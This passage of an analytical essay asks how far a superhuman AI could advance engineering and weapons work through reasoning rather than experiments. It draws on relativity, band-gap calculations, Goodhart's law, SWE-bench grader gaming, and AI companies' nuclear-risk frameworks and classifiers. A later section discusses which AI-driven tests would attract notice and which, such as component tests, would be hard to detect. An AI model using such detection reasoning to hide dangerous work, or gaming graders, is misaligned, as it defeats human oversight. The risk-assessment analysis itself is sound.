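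Novices gained much more on written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the comparison is rough, but the difference fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that some skills are hard to put into words. What participants in the laboratory trial said also fits that view. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch somebody else do the work, as their most useful resource.

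## The dispute over how far reasoning alone could take an AI

The novices in the laboratory trial learned most from watching other people work. Some writers on AI think that much of engineering is learned this way and that no amount of thought can replace such learning. Others expect thought to achieve a great deal. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, as expecting a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as near-light-speed spacecraft, within a year or two. Most writers on both sides accept that AI could become much more capable than people, but they disagree about how much such an AI could do before it measured anything new.

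### Thinking in place of experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede that faster thinking doesn't speed everything up equally. In their example, a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

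1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s).

With f at two thirds, even infinitely fast thought would only triple the speed.

They reply that good thinking can reduce the amount of testing needed, which this objection treats as fixed. An AI might realise that old observations already contain the answer. It might find a quicker test, run many cheap and unreliable tests at once, or combine several questions in one complicated test and separate the results afterwards. It might also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

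Engineers have done most of these things. A better value for Smeaton's coefficient was already in print when the Wrights used the old one, and they tested dozens of miniature wings in their wind tunnel in one autumn. By setting off explosive charges in the F-1 engine, engineers learned from one firing what might have taken hundreds of runs without them. Project First still needed about 2,000 firings over four years, but if a better theory had eliminated nine tenths of them, the rest would have taken about 20 weeks at the same rate.

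Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein. They write that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, which came when astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in May 1919. Careful thinkers could accept the theory sooner, they argue, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. This is a good case of an answer hidden in old measurements. But the eight years run from 1911, when the theory was unfinished. Einstein's prediction then for how far the sun bends starlight that grazes its edge was

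2GM ÷ (c²R) ≈ 0.87 arcseconds,

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the sun's mass and radius. The finished theory of 1915 doubled this to 1.75 arcseconds. German astronomers had travelled to the Crimea to photograph the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. If they had succeeded, they would have contradicted Einstein's published figure. He found the missing factor of two by further thought, which helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but in 1911 he didn't know it was missing. Planets are also easier to reason about than engines, because very few forces affect them.

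Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the first GPS satellites carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, so that the system would work either way. In practice, engineers ran the clock on a 1977 test satellite without the relativistic correction for about 20 days, measured its rate, and then switched the correction on. Preparing for both outcomes was sensible, but the engineers still needed a measurement in orbit to learn which setting was right.

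Hedging is also harder with many uncertainties. If a device depends on ten separate yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers. If the builder's preferred answer to each question has a 90% chance of being right, there is about a 70% chance that the correct combination is among the ten likeliest. If each answer has only a 70% chance, that falls to about 14%. A margin like Hanford's spare tubes avoids this problem because it covers many possible faults at once.

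Space probes and the Human Genome Project are weaker examples. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers take great care to get a probe right because they cannot cheaply fix it after launch. Curiosity's landing shows that this can work, but only after engineers have tested the parts extensively. The genome project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million below its $3 billion budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment that made measuring DNA faster but did not remove the need to measure it.

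### The cost of calculating a band gap

An AI that knows the laws of physics could in principle calculate many things that nobody has measured, but such calculations can take a lot of computation. One example is calculating the band gap of a semiconductor, which is the range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb.

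The band gap follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But every electron repels every other, so physicists cannot solve the equation exactly for one electron at a time. If they divide space into K points in each direction, a direct description of N electrons needs about

K³ᴺ

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, that makes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

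Physicists therefore use approximations. The local density approximation (LDA) treats the electrons roughly as if they moved through an even cloud of other electrons, and its computing time grows as N³. A more accurate method, called GW, takes time that grows as about N⁴. The table assumes, for illustration, a 128-core computer that takes one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons and 100 minutes for the same calculation with GW.

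| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more. GW does much better, but even a careful version published in 2006 was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Methods have improved since then, but none guarantees an error below 1% for an arbitrary new material. With GW, a computer 10,000 times as powerful can handle only ten times as many electrons.

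The dispute is mainly about whether much better approximations exist. AI has become very good at mathematics, so it may well find some, as the EPFL physicists did for heat in a magnetically confined plasma. But some problems may have no method that is both fast and accurate. Even an exact solution would describe an ideal crystal, and someone would still have to measure the impurities in a real block of silicon, much as NIF's scientists have to inspect each target.

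These calculations are useful even when they are wrong by 10%. Physicists use a rough method to reject most of several thousand candidate materials, a better one to reject most of the rest, and then make and test the few that remain. Boeing similarly used simulation to reduce its wind tunnel tests. A laboratory can often measure the gap of a finished sample far more easily than a computer can predict it, so a ban on experiments would handicap an AI most in cases like this.

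### Practice and costly mistakes

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that an AI confined to a datacentre would also lack practice. Reed writes that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that the data needed for most skills does not exist. The internet is full of computer code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like teaching a program chess from commentary instead of from games. Reed thinks that learning more from each example would not help, because there are often no relevant examples.

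Simulated practice has a different weakness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI that improves itself against such graders could keep scoring higher without becoming much more useful. A critic could reply that an AI could learn quickly once it left the datacentre, but Reed doubts that its developers could choose a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

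This argument is most convincing for work that depends on other people's choices, such as selling a product, because no record shows what customers will want next year. Machines are easier to reason about because they obey known laws and engineers have published measurements for generations. The Nth Country physicists had no practice in weapons design, yet reviewers thought their design would work. But they had trained as physicists, and they could not confirm their success without the reviewers. Reed sees a similar problem in simulated practice. Reed also calls the claim about missing data "partly a guess".

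The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI learns more slowly when its mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect tacit knowledge and the social harm of experimenting on people to slow AI's progress in other fields too.

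They also describe a program from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the test data it could use a diagnosis that a doctor had already made, which it could not do for a new patient. The software's tests did not reproduce the conditions in which it would be used, and more testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem.

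In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra divides the proposed limit into two delays: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system still makes mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. The second delay, at least, depends on who is building the system. A car company has to satisfy regulators and customers, but a government at war may accept much larger risks, as the United States did in 1945. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it offers little guidance about weapons.

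### What limits the value of intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows an idea from economics to argue that more intelligence adds little to a project that lacks something else it needs, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that may limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, what people and laws allow, and the laws of physics.

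The limit he calls the need for data corresponds to the missing data in the engineering cases. He writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and that superintelligent physicists might not do much better until they had a bigger accelerator. Intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, is close to the engineers' problem of unsolved equations.

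Amodei thinks intelligence gradually gets around many of these limits, for instance by inventing new instruments. He expects a larger supply of talented researchers to speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that existing knowledge contains unused answers, although biologists still had to turn the idea into a reliable tool in the laboratory.

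He assumes an AI that directs experiments through robots or human assistants, so his forecast does not cover what an AI could do by reasoning alone. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his more moderate tone suggests. All three expect AI to need experiments and to become much better at choosing them, but they disagree about how many it would still need.

### Estimating one technology at a time

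Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggests that forecasters make the argument more specific by choosing one technology, defining it precisely, stating what they assume about the AI, and then estimating how long that AI would take to build it. The group knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that robots could build and found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double the system in weeks.

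Epoch AI defends such paper engineering with two successes. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an argument that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation gives a rocket's gain in speed as

Δv = u ln(m₀ ÷ m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at the start and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Escaping the earth takes about 11.2 km per second. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km per second, roughly what hydrogen and oxygen can provide, the full rocket must weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one. With 2 km per second, a generous figure for gunpowder, it must weigh about 270 times as much, which is hopeless.

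The other success is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for three satellites that would stay above fixed points on the equator and relay signals around the world. It came about 19 years before the first such satellite. Clarke expected the stations to have crews, and he did not know about the earth's natural radiation belts, which scientists discovered in 1958. Neither mistake made the idea unworkable, because engineers had time to deal with both before building anything.

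Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting that a particular machine will work. The rocket equation does not account for combustion instability, and nearly half of new rockets still fail on their first flight. Epoch AI also warns that it selected these examples and that a full list, including the failures, might look much worse. The "classical Super" would belong on that list, since its supporters had favorable calculations for several years.

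The method gives better evidence of what smarter AIs could build than of what they couldn't. If an analyst shows that a billion AIs at the level of human experts could build a device within a few years, smarter AIs could presumably do it too. But smarter AIs might still find a way to build it when the analyst finds none for the expert-level AIs. Such estimates would be more useful if they also listed the quantities nobody had measured, because those are likely to determine how much testing the AI would need.

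### What would have prevented each kind of failure

The table compares four remedies, with examples from the nuclear and aerospace cases.

| Kind of failure | More reading | More thought | More computing | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Sometimes (Smeaton's coefficient) | Could find or limit the gap (Castle Bravo's fallout, atmospheric ignition) | Rarely | Usually necessary (the Wrights' wing) |
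| Omitted effect | Sometimes (whirl flutter), but could mislead (xenon) | Sometimes (inertia coupling) | Only with more complete equations (inertia coupling) | Yes (xenon) |
| Unsolved equations | A little (F-1 injectors) | Sometimes (the classical Super) | Yes, but slowly (NIF) | Yes (F-1, NIF) |
| Unreproduced conditions | Could reveal the mismatch (Orion, X-43A) | Sometimes (the Shuttle's launch model) | Sometimes (the Shuttle's balance) | Usually necessary (Orion, HTV-2) |

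When data is missing, reading helps only if someone has already made the measurement. Reasoning can show that a number is missing or limit how bad its true value might be. A faster computer would mostly produce the same wrong answer sooner, though it might eventually calculate some missing quantities from basic physics. Those calculations would face the same difficulty as with the band gap.

Some calculations failed because they left out a physical effect. Reading existing research could have helped engineers anticipate whirl flutter, and reasoning alone could have been enough to predict inertia coupling. A simulation code that solved the complete equations for a rolling aircraft would also have shown the inertia coupling instability, even if nobody suspected it. Reading could not have revealed xenon's effect on the Hanford reactor, and no code could have predicted it without measured data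 on xenon-135.

More computing helps directly with unsolved equations, but the gains come slowly. Better thinking can help more, as Ulam and Everett showed with the classical Super. Experience with earlier injectors gave the F-1's designers only a starting point, and they still needed test firings. The NIF forecasters also needed data from earlier shots.

Comparing the test records with the planned use could have shown that the tests for Orion and the X-43A had not reproduced flight conditions. Thinking about how quickly a small motor has to start might have corrected the Shuttle's launch model, and modern computing would probably have predicted the orbiter's flap deflection. For Orion's char and the HTV-2's skin, engineers needed to know how a material behaved under conditions they had not tested.

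These judgements benefit from hindsight, which flatters reading and thought, though an AI could investigate far more possible problems than any human team.

### Forecasts of danger

If this record is a good guide, an AI without laboratories would make slower progress on complicated new machines than on mathematics or software, because it would need tests, which take time and might attract notice. Rocket launches and large explosions are hard to hide, so a government worried about such a project could watch for test sites and unusual equipment orders as well as advances in AI. But component tests can be much harder to notice. The Wrights, for example, tested their wings in a bicycle shop.

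The record is much less reassuring when rough success is enough. If a calculation is typically off by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), a device that must come within 10% of its predicted performance has about an 11.5% chance of succeeding, while one that needs only a quarter of the predicted performance has a 98% chance. Trinity counts as a success despite its inaccurate forecast because rough success was enough. Repeated attempts also improve the odds, since a method that works 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

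An AI with access to laboratories would not face the same limits, because it could make the missing measurements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at its top risk level for biology if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole cycle of engineering a biological threat without human intervention. The company says it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A risk assessment should therefore cover a model's access to equipment as well as its scores on written tests, and a model that was safe by itself might need a new assessment when somebody connects it to a robotic laboratory.

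### Nuclear risk in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in new models. These frameworks give nuclear weapons less prominence than biological or chemical ones. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in a "research category", meaning it is still studying how to assess them. It has formal capability thresholds only for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

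In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. The framework states that a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified information and expertise, and that there are large physical barriers, such as access to nuclear material. It adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

The physical barriers are the stronger part of this argument, since the Nth Country Experiment suggests that secrecy protects the design less well than one might hope. But the experiment supports OpenAI's last point. The young physicists found it hard to judge their own design, and an AI company without reviewers who have classified knowledge would find it just as hard to judge a model's answers.

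Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no separate one for nuclear weapons. It lists weapons development among several fields in which automated research could threaten international security. Of these fields, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. It explains that AI research is easier to assess, and that faster progress there could quickly bring on the other threats. Reed would dispute the second reason. If Reed is right, a model could automate AI research and still need years of contact with the physical world before it became dangerous in other fields.

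Anthropic covers nuclear and radiological threats in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with a California law. It has also worked with the NNSA to assess its models. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic has deployed it on conversations with its Claude models.

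In a test on artificial conversations, the classifier recognised almost 95% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms, according to Anthropic. The lack of false alarms matters because genuine cases are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.
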